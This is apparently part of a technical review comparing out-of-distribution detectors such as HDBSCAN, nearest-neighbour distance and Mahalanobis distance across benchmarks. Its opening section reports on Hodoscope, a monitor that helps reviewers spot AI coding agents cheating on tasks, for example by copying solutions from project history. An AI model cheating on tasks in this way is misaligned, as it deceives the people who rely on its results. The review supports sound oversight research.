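*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tests HDBSCAN against its own method, but on a different task. It monitors AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, to help a human reviewer find new kinds of cheating. For example, an agent might copy the solution to a programming task from the project's history.

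A language model summarises each action in two lines, and another model turns the summary into a vector. Zhong and colleagues project these vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar points close together. Hodoscope then looks for places where one group of actions is dense and the others are sparse. The groups may be different agents on the same tasks, or one agent on different tasks.

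Zhong and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on the projected actions of the other groups, then used `approximate_predict` to place the target group's actions in that clustering. They ranked these actions from lowest to highest membership strength. The table shows the average position of the first cheating action over ten runs, so a lower number means less work for the reviewer.

| Test set | Hodoscope | HDBSCAN | Random order |
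|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 20 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 87 | 29 |

HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three sets and worse than a random order on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues also gave it an advantage that a real user wouldn't have, by picking the minimum cluster size that gave the best average rank on each set (128, 256 and 2). Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 on ImpossibleBench and 45 on SWE-bench.

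Zhong and colleagues think HDBSCAN fell behind because it doesn't use the target actions' positions relative to each other. It can detect an action outside the other groups' clusters, but can't distinguish a single oddity from part of a repeated pattern. A version of their method that used only the target group's density still found the first case on SWE-bench at position 4.

An OOD detector usually can't use that information, since it has to judge each new input as it arrives. The task also differs because the vectors describe summaries of an agent's actions rather than the monitored network's activations, and because the target actions themselves influenced the t-SNE projection. The rank of the first hit doesn't measure a false alarm rate or a miss rate.

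The choice of score may also have hurt HDBSCAN's results. All actions outside the clusters have a membership strength of 0, so they tie as the most anomalous, however unusual each one is. If many harmless actions fell outside the clusters, the score could not rank the cheating ones above them. A GLOSH score or a nearest-neighbour distance would have given these actions different scores, but the comparison included neither.

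### OOD inputs inside dense regions

HDBSCAN, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance all treat inputs near the bulk of the reference data as in-distribution, so they all fail when a network gives OOD inputs the same features as in-distribution ones.

They can even do worse than chance. Suppose a single feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs, and the same distribution with standard deviation 0.1 for OOD inputs. The OOD inputs then lie closer to the centre than most ID inputs. If the score is the distance from the mean, the AUROC is

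$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.1) \approx 0.063$$

Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.937, so the feature contains the necessary information. But a user without OOD examples has no reason to flag the most typical-looking inputs. With any reasonable setting, HDBSCAN would place nearly all of these OOD inputs in a cluster, since they lie where the reference points are densest.

The near-OOD results in Yahiaoui and colleagues' tests are consistent with such an overlap. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.902 on far-OOD images but 0.711 on near-OOD images, and Mahalanobis distance to class means fell from 0.743 to 0.554. The top softmax probability did better than both on near-OOD images, at 0.760.

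One possible reason is that class scores give more weight to the features that distinguish the classes, while a plain distance counts every coordinate equally. An unfamiliar animal may lie close to several classes in feature space, yet the classifier may still split its probability among them. Weighting the boxes by class probability uses some of this information, and it raised their near-OOD score on ImageNet from 0.755 to 0.786. The HDBSCAN detector doesn't use class probabilities. It could run alongside a softmax threshold in a classifier, but a network like the radio receiver doesn't produce probabilities of this kind.

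### How the test conditions change the ranking

How the simpler detectors rank depends on the network that supplies the features. Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table shows AUROC on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet.

| Network | k-th nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis, class means |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.902 | 0.743 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
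| Swin-T | 0.894 | 0.915 |

Mahalanobis distance is far behind on the ResNet but ahead on both transformers, so testing only the ResNet would be misleading. In a larger study of pretrained image models, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz also found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors changed substantially with the pretraining data and fine-tuning method. They link these changes to the geometry of the ID features.

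The choice of ID data can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested ODIN, which rescales the class scores and slightly alters the input before taking the top softmax probability. With faces as the ID data, ODIN scored 0.94 and the plain softmax probability scored 0.85, but with house numbers ODIN scored 0.89 and the plain softmax probability 0.96.

Two detectors can match on one performance measure and differ on another, even with the same network and images. For near-OOD images on CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour detector and relative Mahalanobis distance both had an AUROC of 0.80. Relative Mahalanobis distance was clearly better at the FPR95 threshold, with a rate of 55% against 61% for the nearest-neighbour detector. Small differences in AUROC also mean little on their own, since Yahiaoui and colleagues report margins of up to 1.2 percentage points around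 some of their CIFAR-100 averages.
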